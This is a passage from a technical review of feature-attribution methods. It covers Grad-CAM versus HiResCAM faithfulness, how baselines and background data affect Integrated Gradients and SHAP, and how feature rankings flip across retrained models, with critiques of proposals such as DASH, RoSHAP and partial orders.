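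Grad-CAM's maps can look better even though they are less faithful. Crowd workers who compared 250 pairs of maps judged Grad-CAM's to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object for most classes. Grad-CAM's maps also matched the objects' outlines slightly better. Draelos and Carin reasonably conclude that overlap with the object is a poor test of an explanation, since a model may recognise a train by its tracks.

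Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, prove a related result for a network with one convolutional layer, max pooling and one linear layer. They draw the weights at random but set those for the lower half of the image to 0, so the network doesn't use that half. With more than 20 channels, the expected Grad-CAM score at a location in that half is still positive wherever the image isn't black. The theorem is weaker than it sounds because, with random weights, the sum inside the final ReLU is as likely to be negative as positive, and the ReLU makes the average positive by setting negative values to 0.

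Their experiment with a trained network is more convincing. They modified VGG-16 so that its dense layers received nothing from the bottom 9 of the 14 rows in the last convolutional layer. Because filters overlap, some pixels level with the disconnected rows still influenced the connected ones, but the bottom 24% of the image could not affect the prediction. The network reached 87.0% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, and Grad-CAM still gave positive scores in that bottom 24%. HiResCAM would give 0 in the disconnected rows, because all the gradients there are 0.

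Using one weight per channel also guarantees a kind of equal shares, since two locations with identical activations always get the same Grad-CAM score, even when later layers treat them differently. Averaging gradients over locations can also prevent jumps. Suppose max pooling reduces one channel's two activations to the larger one, which becomes the class score. When the activations change from (1, 1.001) to (1.001, 1), HiResCAM jumps from (0, 1.001) to (1.001, 0), while Grad-CAM moves only from (0.5, 0.5005) to (0.5005, 0.5). If a linear layer directly follows the activations, HiResCAM has fixed weights and is both faithful and stable.

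### Variants based on axioms

Several variants start from the classical axioms. Fu and colleagues introduced XGrad-CAM in 2020 to satisfy sensitivity (a feature that changes the output should get a nonzero score) and conservation, another name for completeness, as far as possible. Its channel weight is an average of the gradients in which locations with larger activations count for more:

w_k = Σ_p g_k(p) A_k(p) / S_k.

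Before the final ReLU, XGrad-CAM's heatmap sums to Σ g_k(p) A_k(p), which equals the score if the layers above are linear or ReLU layers without biases. XGrad-CAM passes the duplication test, because halving the gradients halves each copy's weight. But in the example with three locations, it gives the same scores as Grad-CAM, (2, 2, 2). Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that XGrad-CAM, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM all use one weight per channel, so they can highlight regions that the model ignores.

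*Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021) addresses the problem that motivated DeepLIFT, which is that gradients can be 0 at an input where the features matter. It averages Grad-CAM maps over images between a baseline and the input. Each of those maps can highlight an unused region, so their average can too. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) applies Integrated Gradients to the locations of the feature grid, without averaging gradients across them. A location that the later layers ignore then scores 0, which satisfies the dummy axiom. This version also has the weaknesses of Integrated Gradients, including attributions that can jump in ReLU networks.

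## How the baseline or background data changes the result

Whether a method satisfies an axiom can depend on the baseline or background data. Integrated Gradients preserves the total score of two copied features if both have the same baseline value, but not if the baseline is (0, 1). Its scores for max(x1, x2) jump at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), but not with a baseline of (0, −1). A claim that Integrated Gradients satisfies or violates an axiom is therefore incomplete without the baseline, as is a claim about SHAP without the background data.

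### Single baselines and the input-shift test

For the model 3x1 + x2 at the input (1, 1), Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives the two features scores of (3, 1). Suppose an engineer adds 2 to every input and subtracts 8 from the model's bias to compensate. The input is now (3, 3) and the model still returns 4, but the scores with a zero baseline become (9, 3). Completeness still holds, because the scores sum to 12 and the new model's output rises by 12, from −8 at the baseline to 4 at the input. If the baseline also moves by 2, to (2, 2), the scores stay at (3, 1).

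Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) introduced this test in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* and called the property input invariance. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then made a second network for values from −1 to 0 by changing only the first-layer biases, so the weights, predictions and gradients stayed the same. Implementation invariance doesn't cover this case, because the two networks take different inputs and so compute different functions.

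A vector of zeros is a black image in the first encoding and a white image in the second. Integrated Gradients gives a score of 0 to any pixel that equals its baseline, so with a zero baseline, the black background scores 0 in the first network and the fully white parts of the digit score 0 in the second. The heatmaps therefore differed, but they were identical when Kindermans and colleagues used a black image as the baseline in both encodings. With the zero baseline, averaging over noisy copies of the image did not remove the difference.

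They also shifted every image by a checkered pattern, and Integrated Gradients then failed with every baseline they tried, including the black one. That failure comes more from how they defined black than from the method. They filled the whole black image with the smallest pixel value in the dataset, so it couldn't shift with the pattern. If the baseline used each pixel's own minimum or average across the dataset, it would shift by exactly the pattern, and the scores would stay the same. A real image from the dataset would work too.

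DeepLIFT depends on a zero baseline in the same way. SHAP passes the input-shift test if its background consists of real rows, because these shift with the data. It also passes when a feature is replaced by its logarithm, whereas Integrated Gradients may not, because the straight path it follows in the logarithm is a curve in the original feature. Permutation importance, mutual information and HSIC also pass the input-shift test. Grad-CAM passes if the biases completely absorb the shift, because the activations in its chosen layer then don't change.

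### Averaging over baselines

Any single baseline color makes pixels of that color impossible to highlight. To avoid this, Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, averaged over baselines from the data. Their method, expected gradients, gives feature i the score

EG_i(x) = E[(x_i − b_i) · ∂f/∂x_i(b + t(x − b))],

where b is a random background row and t is uniform between 0 and 1. For a fixed b, averaging over t gives the Integrated Gradients score, so expected gradients is the average of those scores over the background. The scores satisfy completeness.

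Software can estimate both averages at once by drawing a new b and a new t for each gradient evaluation, instead of computing a full integral for every baseline. Erion and colleagues needed this speed because they penalised networks for implausible attributions during training. One draw per training example was enough for this, because each pass through the data used every row as a baseline.

Expected gradients beat Integrated Gradients on 17 of 18 benchmark measures with synthetic data, usually by a few percent. The reported p-value of 0.00007 assumes that the 18 measures are independent, but they are variations on one idea applied to the same kind of data.

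Averaging over baselines drawn from the background removes the jump in the scores for max(x1, x2). At the input (1, 1), any baseline with b1 > b2 gives the scores (1 − b1, 0), because x1 is larger along the whole line before the input. A baseline with b1 < b2 gives (0, 1 − b2). In both cases, moving the input slightly can take only the last part of the line across the kink, so the scores change only slightly. The scores jump only when b1 = b2, which has probability 0 if the background has a continuous density.

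Suppose the baselines are uniform over the square from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Moving the input from (1, 1.001) to (1.001, 1) then changes the scores only from about (0.164, 0.170) to (0.170, 0.164). Strictly, the stability axiom (A1) still fails, because the ratio of score change to input change has no upper limit. When the input moves from (1, 1 + ε) to (1 + ε, 1), this ratio is about ln(1/ε) − 1/2, which is 6.4 for ε = 0.001 and 13.3 for ε = 0.000001. It keeps growing because the scores from baselines very near the diagonal are still very sensitive to the input. Such slow growth hardly matters in practice, since the same ratios with a zero baseline are 1,001 and about a million. But if x1 and x2 are exact copies in the data, the jump returns, as it does for DeepSHAP.

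The average also hides differences between baselines. For max(x1, x2) at (1, 1), the baseline (0, −1) gives attributions of (1, 0) and the baseline (−1, 0) gives (0, 1). Their average is (1/2, 1/2), which is also the attribution for (x1 + x2)/2 with a zero baseline. A user who sees only (1/2, 1/2) can't tell whether each feature explains half of the change under every baseline or all of it under half of the baselines.

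Scores with opposite signs can also cancel when averaged. In the model 3x1 + x2, the value x1 = 1 scores 3 against a baseline of 0 and −3 against a baseline of 2, so its average score is 0 even though it matters in both comparisons. Reporting the spread of the scores along with the average would reveal both problems.

### When the background shifts

The distributional-robustness axiom (A4), as Sengupta and colleagues state it, doesn't cover a shift in the background data, because it compares averages of one fixed scoring rule, and changing the background changes that rule.

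Interventional SHAP changes continuously with the background data if the model is Lipschitz with constant L. Let Z be a row from the old background and Z′ a row from the new one, paired so that their average distance is W1, the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two backgrounds.

1. For any set S of present features, the composite inputs built from Z and Z′ differ only in the absent features. They are at most ‖Z − Z′‖ apart, so the model's outputs differ by at most L‖Z − Z′‖.
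2. Averaging over the pairs shows that v(S) changes by at most L · W1.
3. Each rise v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) therefore changes by at most 2L · W1, and so does each score.

For the model 3x1 + x2, raising the average of x1 in the background data by 0.1 lowers x1's score by 0.3, while the bound is 0.63. If x1 also rises by 0.1 in every explained row, x1's score stays the same.

Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, state a similar bound with the maximum mean discrepancy in place of W1. They require only that the model's outputs never exceed a constant C, and conclude that v(S) changes by at most C times the discrepancy. But the bound also needs the model to be smooth on the scale of the kernel. If two samples have m points each, and every point is far from all the others, the discrepancy between the samples shrinks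 in proportion to 1/√m. A model can still return 1 near every point of the first sample and −1 near every point of the second, so v(∅) changes by 2.

Integrated Gradients has no such guarantee for networks with kinks. For max(x1, x2) at (1, 1), moving the baseline from (0.001, 0) to (0, 0.001) changes the scores from (0.999, 0) to (0, 0.999). For smooth models, the bound for input changes also applies to baseline changes, because swapping the input and the baseline only reverses the signs of the scores. The expected gradients scores then change by at most a constant times the W1 distance between the two backgrounds, if the backgrounds are bounded.

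DeepSHAP with the Rescale rule falls between interventional SHAP and Integrated Gradients in its sensitivity to the background. Its multipliers treat the input and the baseline symmetrically, so the earlier condition for input changes also applies to baseline changes, with the roles reversed. If no ReLU receives exactly 0 at the input being explained, the scores on a bounded background change by at most a constant times the W1 distance between the old and new backgrounds. For x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2), the ReLU receives exactly 0 at (1, 1), and the scores make the same jump as those of Integrated Gradients.

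Conditional SHAP scores can jump after a small change in the data distribution, even for a linear model. Let x1 be ε or −ε and x2 be 1 or −1, each with equal probability, and let the model return x2. If the signs always agree, x1 determines x2. At (ε, 1), v(∅) = 0 and v({1}) = v({2}) = v({1, 2}) = 1, so each feature scores 1/2. If the signs are independent, v({1}) falls to 0, and the scores are 0 for x1 and 1 for x2. Flipping the sign of x1 in half the rows turns the first distribution into the second. Each flip moves a row by 2ε, so the Wasserstein-1 distance between the distributions is at most ε. Interventional SHAP gives (0, 1) in both cases.

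Standardising x1 would make the two distributions in this example far apart, but the problem returns if x1 = c + εx2, where c is an independent coin flip, 1 or −1. The variance of x1 is then close to 1, but x1 still determines x2. Replacing x2 in the formula for x1 with an independent random sign moves the data by at most ε, and the score of x1 at (1 + ε, 1) again falls from 1/2 to 0.

The stability of conditional SHAP depends on how much the conditional distributions change. Suppose that, for every set S, the distribution of the absent features given x_S changes by at most τ in total variation, and the outputs never exceed B in magnitude. Then v(S) changes by at most 2Bτ, by the same step Lin and colleagues use for input changes, and each score changes by at most 4Bτ. In the example, τ is 1/2 however small ε is. Software that estimates these distributions from limited data would probably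 smooth over this detail, but its scores would then depend on the amount of smoothing.

### How many background rows are enough

Scores also vary with the random sample of background rows, because most users take m rows instead of the full dataset. Interventional SHAP averages baseline scores over these rows, so if the software evaluates every feature set exactly, the score of feature i has a standard error of s_i/√m, where s_i is the standard deviation of the feature's baseline scores across rows. For the model 3x1 + x2 with features of variance 1, the standard errors with 100 rows are 0.3 for x1 and 0.1 for x2. Making them ten times smaller takes 10,000 rows.

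Small errors can reorder features with similar scores. Suppose two independent, normally distributed features each have a weight of 3 and a variance of 1, and their true scores are 1.0 and 0.9. The wrong feature ranks first in 41% of samples of 100 background rows, and still does in 17% of samples of 1,600 rows.

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained the same predictions of the same model five times, each time with a different background sample of 100 rows. For a tabular neural network trained on Give Me Some Credit, a credit-scoring dataset, the three most important features differed between two runs in 49% of comparisons. With 1,600 rows, they differed in 19%. The most important feature varied across the five runs for 67.7% of the 9,000 applicants.

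The scores differed from those computed with the full background by only about 0.01 or less on average, so most of the reordering probably involved features with nearly equal scores. But an applicant who receives only a list of top reasons would not know the scores were so close. In one case from a German credit dataset, the model predicted bad credit risk with a probability of 0.94, and the number of existing credits ranked anywhere from second to eleventh across the five runs.

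Some noise remains even with the full training set as background. Disagreement on a small diabetes dataset fell to about zero, but on the German data, two runs for the neural networks still gave different top-three sets in roughly 9–13% of comparisons. The software evaluated at most 1,024 of the 65,536 possible sets of the German data's 16 features, and the choice of which sets to evaluate adds its own error.

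*Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026), a study of alkali-activated slag, compared backgrounds of 50, 100, 150 and 200 points and found negligible differences between 150 and 200. This is a weak test if the larger sample contains the smaller one, because the two then share most of their error. Comparing two separate samples of 200 would better estimate the noise.

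In an earlier experiment, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (*An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, 2022) used DeepExplainer, the SHAP package's fast method for neural networks, to explain a network that predicted deaths in intensive care. They drew 100 background datasets of each size. By the formula above, going from 100 to 1,000 rows should cut the variance of the scores tenfold. The measured reductions ranged from about 5-fold for heart rate to 23-fold for sodium.

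Rankings of features by total importance across all patients also became steadier, but not fully stable. Yuan and colleagues split each ranking into quarters and measured how much the features in each quarter overlapped between backgrounds. The average overlap rose from 0.87 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. A stricter measure, based on whether neighbouring features kept their exact order, rose from 0.43 to 0.64. The most and least important features had steadier ranks than those in the middle.

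Choosing background rows more carefully can reduce the number needed. Baniecki and colleagues select a small set of real rows whose distribution closely matches the full dataset. For SHAP on five datasets, this reduced the average error by 21–45% compared with random samples of the same size. The error with m random rows is proportional to 1/√m, so a 40% reduction is equivalent to using about 2.8 times as many random rows.

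The rankings improved less consistently. Hwang and colleagues tested the same selection method with 100 rows and the same type of neural network on three datasets.

| Dataset | Different leading feature, random rows | Different leading feature, selected rows |
|---|---|---|
| German credit | 4.4% of comparisons | 4.9% |
| Diabetes | 5.9% | 7.3% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 42.9% | 32.0% |

Summarising the background by cluster centers instead makes repeated runs agree, but can move them all away from the full-data result. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, cluster centers gave a different top three features from the full background in 89% of comparisons, while random rows did so in 6%. Cluster centers preserve the average of the data but reduce its spread. For a standard normal feature, the centers of two equal clusters are about 0.8 and −0.8, so the average output of the model x1²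 is about 0.64 instead of 1. A linear model would not be affected, since its scores depend only on the average.

### Choosing a reference

Published advice differs partly because its authors are solving different problems.

| Reference | Recommended or used by | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A baseline with an output near zero, such as a black image | Sundararajan and colleagues | A zero vector may stop being black when the encoding changes |
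| Random training rows as baselines | Erion and colleagues | The average hides differences between baselines |
| 100 random rows | SHAP documentation | Top features may change from sample to sample |
| As many random rows as the user can afford | Yuan and colleagues | Cost rises in proportion to the number of rows |
| A small set that matches the full distribution | Baniecki and colleagues | Rankings may still change |

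To find a background size that runs in an acceptable time, Yuan and colleagues suggest timing a trial run with 100 rows and scaling up the result. Even with 100 background rows, Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain the 9,000 credit applicants. They recommend repeating the explanation with different samples and reporting how much the scores and ranks vary. This is more useful than setting a fixed number of rows because it shows which parts of a ranking users can trust.

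*Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) recommends background rows that resemble the input. On data from a medical clinic, this made the scores from three SHAP estimators about 36% less variable than with random rows. On data from a retail store, the reduction in variability was statistically significant for only one estimator. Less variable scores aren't necessarily better explanations, since all the scores would be 0 in every run if every background row were identical to the input.

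Using similar rows as the background also changes which comparison the scores explain. Suppose a model computes an applicant's risk as 3x1 + x2, and the applicant's features are (1, 3). If all applicants average (0, 1), the interventional scores are (3, 2), and x1 contributes most. If approved applicants average (0, −1), using them as the background gives scores of (3, 4), and x2 contributes most. The first scores explain why this applicant is riskier than applicants in general, and the second explain why they are riskier than approved applicants. It therefore makes sense to choose the comparison before considering sample size.

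*RelShap* (2026) argues that it makes little difference whether the background comes from the training set or the full dataset, as long as the two have similar distributions. The bound above supports this for interventional SHAP with a Lipschitz model, but not for conditional SHAP. A deliberately skewed background can distort the scores enough to mislead an audit. Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report the reference with every attribution, whether it is a zero vector, the average of the data, a sample of training rows or a task-specific choice such as a blurred copy of the image. For a random sample, readers also need to know its size and how the researchers drew it.

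## Why retrained models rank correlated features differently

The bounds for parameter closeness don't cover a model retrained from a new random seed, because its weights can be entirely different. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, a May 2026 preprint, independent researchers Drake Caraker, Bryan Arnold and David Rhoads study how such retraining affects feature rankings. They trained 50 models on breast tumour measurements using XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting, which adds decision trees one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones. They ranked each model's features by mean absolute SHAP score.

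Two of the features, worst perimeter and worst area, have a correlation of 0.98, and 48% of the models ranked them in the less common order. This share, called the flip rate, can be at most 50%. It was above 10% for 162 of the 435 pairs of features. Some of this disagreement arose because each seed also drew a new split into training and test data. With the split fixed, the number of pairs above 10% fell to 102.

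### The Rashomon property and the impossibility proof

Caraker and colleagues say that a class of models has the Rashomon property if, for any two features in a correlated group, one model scores the first higher and another scores the second higher. The formal definition doesn't require the two models to be equally good, but they can be if swapping two such features, x1 and x2, leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. In that case, exchanging the two inputs in any model that scores x1 higher produces a model that has the same expected error and scores x2 higher.

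They then ask for a ranking with three properties:

- Faithful: if a model scores x1 above x2, the ranking puts x1 above x2.
- Stable: the same ranking applies to every model.
- Complete: the ranking decides every pair. (This has nothing to do with the completeness axiom about the sum of the scores.)

No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if the Rashomon property holds. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, say x1. If the ranking is also stable, it puts x1 first even for the model that scores x2 higher, so it isn't faithful to that model.

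The theorem follows almost directly from its premise, since one ranking can't match two models that disagree. Faithfulness as defined requires an order for every pair of features with unequal scores, so it conflicts with stability even without completeness. Completeness matters only if "faithful" has the weaker meaning of never reversing a model's order. A ranking could then be both faithful and stable by leaving x1 and x2 unranked.

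The theorem also concerns the ranks of scores, not their sizes, so it doesn't contradict the function-closeness bounds for SHAP, which allow nearly equal scores to swap places. But scores can differ much more between retrained models, as in the linear models with equal predictions and very different weights.

Correlation is neither necessary nor sufficient for frequent rank flips. In a linear regression on 200 rows with two features of variance 1 and noise of variance 1, the difference between the two estimated coefficients has a standard deviation of √(2/(200(1 − ρ))), where ρ is the correlation between the features. If the true coefficients are positive, the normal approximation gives these flip rates across fresh samples.

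| Correlation | Standard deviation of the difference | Flip rate, true gap of 0.2 | Flip rate, no true gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 26% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 42% | 50% |

Correlation adds noise when comparing two features' importance, which matters when the true difference is small. Equally important features swap ranks half the time even if they are independent. In Lending Club loan data, applicants' age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but Caraker and colleagues found that their ranking was stable because age contributed about three times as much.

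### How unequal the scores become

A flip matters more when each model strongly favours one of the features. For gradient boosting, Caraker and colleagues put the ratio between the favoured feature's score and its partner's at 1/(1 − ρ²), or 5.3 at ρ = 0.9. They assume that a feature's score is proportional to the number of splits that use it. They also assume that in an ensemble of T trees, the feature the first tree picks gets T/(2 − ρ²) splits, while each feature correlated with it gets (1 − ρ²) times as many. With 100 one-split trees and ρ = 0.9, the counts are 84 and 16.

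The split-count formulas come from a rough argument that once the model has used x1, only the part of x2 that x1 can't predict is still useful, and that part has variance 1 − ρ². For a group of five features, the formulas would require 100 one-split trees to make 148 splits. In simulations with groups of that size, the measured ratios of split counts were far from those the formulas give.

| | Ratio at ρ = 0.3 | Ratio at ρ = 0.9 |
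|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1.10 | 5.26 |
| Trees of depth 1 | 1.28 | 1.99 |
| Trees of depth 3 | 1.19 | 1.30 |
| Trees of depth 6 | 1.65 | 1.90 |
| Trees of depth 10 | 2.23 | 2.49 |

Their correction replaces ρ² with 0.64ρ², because a single split captures only 2/π, or about 0.64, of the variance of a normally distributed feature. The corrected ratio at ρ = 0.9 is 2.1, which suits one-split trees. But the corrected ratio never exceeds 2.8, however high the correlation, which undercuts the preprint's main claim that the ratio grows without limit.

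They give an infinite ratio at any positive correlation for Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty λ on the sum of the coefficients' magnitudes. They assume that Lasso keeps exactly one feature from each correlated group, which is not generally true. Suppose the outcome is x1 + x2, both features have variance 1, and their correlation ρ is 0.9. Minimising half the mean squared error plus the penalty gives both features a coefficient of 1 − λ/(1 + ρ). With λ = 0.19, both coefficients are 0.9 and the ratio is 1. In small samples, Lasso does often drop one of two near-copies, which makes the ratio infinite.

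In a random forest, each tree trains separately, so a feature used in early trees gains no advantage in later ones. If each of 100 trees picks one of two equivalent features at random, a typical result is 55 against 45, a ratio of 1.2. With 10,000 trees, it is 5,050 against 4,950, a ratio of 1.02. The scores converge, but any difference between them still determines which feature ranks higher. Caraker and colleagues argue this case informally and report no experiment on it.

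### What the proof checker verified

The preprint comes with 305 theorems and lemmas checked by Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. These checks show that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe real training.

| Claim | What Lean checked | What remains assumed |
|---|---|---|
| No ranking is faithful, stable and complete | The proof | The Rashomon property |
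| Ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) for gradient boosting | The algebra | The split counts and the proportional scores |
| Averaging gives interchangeable features equal scores | The proof | Each feature leads in equally many models, and scores per split are the same in all of them |
| Convergence for random forests | Nothing | The whole argument |

The assumption of proportional scores holds only approximately. On the tumour data, the score per split typically varied between features by about 35% of its average for one-split trees and 66% for trees of depth 6.

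Formalising the work was still useful because it exposed two contradictions in the original assumptions. One assumption was that every collection of models is balanced, meaning that each feature leads equally often. This is false for a collection of 50 identical models, because the same feature leads in all of them.

The preprint still contains other errors. One appendix states that a fixed ranking of m interchangeable features has an average rank correlation of −1/(m − 1) with a model's own ranking, but the correct value is 0. For two features, the formula gives −1, so the fixed ranking would always be wrong, whereas the preprint's main result implies that it is right half the time.

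### The survey of 77 datasets

To find out how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They counted a dataset as unstable if at least one pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5 had a flip rate above 10%, meaning at least 3 of the 20 models ranked the pair in the opposite order from the majority. 52 of the datasets (68%) were unstable. When they varied the tree depth, learning rate and number of trees on a subset of eight datasets, the unstable share ranged from 50% to 75%.

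They call 68% a conservative lower bound because the survey has only 32% power at the threshold, meaning that a pair with a true flip rate of exactly 10% has a 32% chance of showing at least three dissenting models. Elsewhere they give the power as about 60%, which is correct for a true flip rate of 15%.

The count of unstable datasets could be too high, even though the test has low power for single pairs, because one pair is enough to mark a dataset as unstable. A pair with a true flip rate of 5% is flagged as unstable by chance 7.5% of the time. A dataset with 30 such pairs, if they were independent, would have a 90% chance of counting as unstable, although none of its pairs is truly above the threshold. This may partly explain why the share of unstable datasets was 35% among those with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest. The count also includes flips between features that hardly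 matter to the model.

The seeds could change the models only because XGBoost was set to train each tree on a random sample of the rows and features. In a separate test without this sampling, all 50 models ranked the features identically. But training on different subsets of the rows again produced flip rates of up to about 50%, so the agreement was not evidence that the ranking was reliable.

### Averaging over models

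The solution that Caraker and colleagues propose, called DASH, is to train M models with different seeds and average their mean absolute SHAP scores. Let Δ be the average gap between two features' scores and σ the standard deviation of that gap across models. The gap in the averaged scores then has a standard deviation of σ/√M. If it is roughly normal, the average puts the features in the wrong order with probability Φ(−Δ√M/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. To keep this below 5%, one needs

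M ≥ 2.71 σ²/Δ².

A gap of half a standard deviation requires 11 models. For worst perimeter and worst area, the gap is about 0.15 standard deviations, so the formula gives about 120 models. Even then, two separate ensembles would rank the two features differently about 9.5% of the time, because either could get the order wrong.

They recommend estimating Δ and σ from a pilot run of five models, but five is too few for the difficult pairs. The estimate of Δ/σ then has a standard error of about 0.45, three times the true value for perimeter and area. A pilot that overestimates the ratio by chance could make eight models look like plenty.

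In simulations with correlations from 0.5 to 0.9, averaging 25 models cut the flip rate from 16–19% to 3–4%. On the tumour data, the flip rate for perimeter and area was 45% for single models, 30% for ensembles of 25 and 0% for ensembles of 50. The 0% is probably uninformative, because only 50 models were available and every ensemble of 50 different models was therefore the same. The formula predicts errors in about 14% of independent ensembles of that size.

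When Δ is 0, training more models cannot settle the order, and the averages of a finite ensemble will almost never be exactly equal, so ties have to come from a statistical test. Caraker and colleagues divide the gap between the averages by its standard error and treat the pair as tied if the result is below 1.96. Such ties can be awkward to report because x1 may tie with x2 and x2 with x3 while x1 still ranks above x3.

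Averaging over M models takes M times as much training, and the result no longer explains the model in use. If half the models are 4x1 and half are 4x2, the average gives equal credit to both features, which is wrong for every model. This matters when explaining individual decisions. In a simulated lending example with five correlated income features, the main reason for refusal depended on which of 25 models was used for 43% of 6,602 declined applicants. DASH gave each applicant one consistent reason, but the lender used a single model to decide, and the main reason under that model may have been different. For debugging a deployed model, the preprint sensibly recommends using that model's SHAP scores with a warning about instability.

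Changing only the seed also leaves out the luck of the training sample. If the sample happens to favour x1, larger ensembles trained on it will settle on x1, even if another sample would have favoured x2. Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, include this source of variation by refitting the model on bootstrap samples, which draw rows from the data with replacement. For each refit, they add up a feature's absolute SHAP scores over the rows left out of the sample. The feature's final score is

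(1 − P₀) m²/s,

where P₀ is the share of refits in which the total is zero, m is the median of the nonzero totals and s is the standard deviation of all the totals. A feature ranks high if models use it often, heavily and consistently.

This formula penalises duplicated features. Suppose each refit uses one of two copies at random, giving that copy a total of 10 and the other 0. Each copy then has P₀ = 0.5, m = 10 and s = 5, so it scores 10. A weaker feature with totals of 4 ± 0.5 scores 32 and outranks both. The scores measure how dependable each column is, but they would mislead someone who wants to know which quantity matters most.

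Xiang and colleagues also prove that a feature's total is approximately normal, so a few refits are enough to estimate its distribution. The proof assumes that different rows' scores are independent, but all the rows in a refit share one model. In the example with two copies, the scores in a refit are either all zero or all nonzero, so the total is always 0 or 10.

In their simulation, 10 of 1,000 features carried signal. Rankings based on 1,000 refits and on 10 refits both placed eight of those ten features in the top 12. According to the published table, a single SHAP run placed only five there and gave the strongest feature a score of 0. That feature had a nonzero total in each of the 1,000 refits, so the single run was either very unusual or not trained comparably.

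### Ranges and partial orders

Averaging produces one score per feature. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici instead report "model class reliance", the range from the lowest to the highest permutation importance among the near-best models. In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) rank two features only when all such models agree on their order, which gives a partial order with the other pairs left unranked.

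A partial order can rank two features even when their importance ranges overlap. Suppose the outcome is 2x1 + 2x2 + 0.9x3 plus noise. All three features have variance 1, x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.9, and x3 is independent of both. The models being compared are all linear models whose expected squared error is within 0.2 of the best. For a model with coefficients b1, b2 and b3, shuffling x1 raises the error by 2b1(3.8 − 0.9b2), and shuffling x3 raises it by 1.8b3.

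| Feature | Range of permutation importance |
|---|---|
| x1 | 2.2 to 17.4 |
| x2 | 2.2 to 17.4 |
| x3 | 0.8 to 2.4 |

In every model in the set, x1 and x2 each score at least 0.49 higher than x3, even though the ranges of x1 and x3 in the table overlap. Lowering the score of x1 and raising that of x3 both use up the permitted extra error, and no model in the set combines enough of both to reverse their order. A partial order based on these scores therefore puts x1 and x2 above x3 and leaves x1 and x2 unranked relative to each other.

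Laberge and colleagues motivate the method with five neural networks trained on a function that treats x1 and x2 alike. At an input where the two features had equal values, the averaged model ranked x2 above x1, with SHAP scores of 4.65 and 3.90. Four of the five networks gave the same order, but the fifth had the second-lowest test error. A partial order of the features based on all five networks does not rank x1 against x2, but it places both above x3.

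This is a fair criticism of averaging without a test for ties. If the two scores varied independently across the networks, the gap between them would be about 1.7 standard errors, so the pair would be tied under the test that Caraker and colleagues later proposed.

Partial orders have two practical drawbacks. They depend on how much extra error one allows, since a higher allowance admits more models that rank the features differently. They also require a search over all the good models, which is hard for most model classes. Laberge and colleagues provide methods for additive models, kernel ridge regression and random forests, but checking a handful of trained neural networks can only suggest which comparisons hold across all the good ones.

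### Neural networks across seeds

Neural networks vary at least as much as boosted trees in the available experiments. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 small networks on the tumour data, and 87% of feature pairs had a flip rate above 10%. They computed the scores with KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP by sampling, so sampling error could have caused some flips. But most of the instability came from retraining. When they explained one fixed network 20 times with different background samples, only 11% of pairs exceeded that rate with 50 background rows, and 4% with 200.

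The share of unstable pairs also depends on the attribution method. For 50 XGBoost models on the same data, 41% of pairs passed the instability threshold with TreeSHAP and 91% with permutation importance. According to the preprint, 97% of the pairs unstable under TreeSHAP were also unstable under permutation importance, but about 91% would be expected by chance.

They also fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, with five seeds and compared how much attention neighbouring words received. The order was unstable for 14.5% of word pairs, including "not" and "bad". This is weak evidence about attribution, because one model out of five ordering a pair differently is enough to pass the 10% threshold, and attention weights are not SHAP scores.

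Attributions for groups of features tend to be more stable across retrained models than scores for individual features, especially when one group clearly dominates. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) examines neural networks that plan vehicle routes, with each version of the network trained from four seeds. Gradient attributions for two seeds agreed on the most important stop only about half the time, because many stops had similar scores. They agreed on the most important family of features in 95–99% of cases for one architecture, but in only about 63% for others whose decisions drew on many features.

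*Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) shows the same pattern when the training data change. SHAP rankings from different cross-validation folds had rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.94 over all features, but only 0.57 to 0.66 within a group of 7 to 12 entropy features, some of which share inputs. A single swap also changes the correlation more when so few features are ranked.

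For image networks, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) reports that correlations computed from attribution maps were stable across seeds for ResNet50 and InceptionV3. These correlations summarise whole sets of maps, so they can stay the same even when the map for a particular image changes.

*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) separates the effect of the model's seed from that of the explainer's. The experiment used counterfactual explanations to compute importance scores for 100 students from each of four online courses. The scores differed greatly across five model seeds but much less across five explainer seeds, with almost no differences across explainer seeds for two of the courses. Rerunning the explainer on one trained model would therefore have made the scores seem more stable than they were.

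Changing the seed reveals only some of the disagreement. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) distinguishes retraining noise within one architecture from disagreement between model classes that predict equally well. Averaging over 25 boosted models reduces the noise among boosted models, but a neural network with the same accuracy may still rank the features differently.

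## Limits on any complete, linear or recourse-giving attribution

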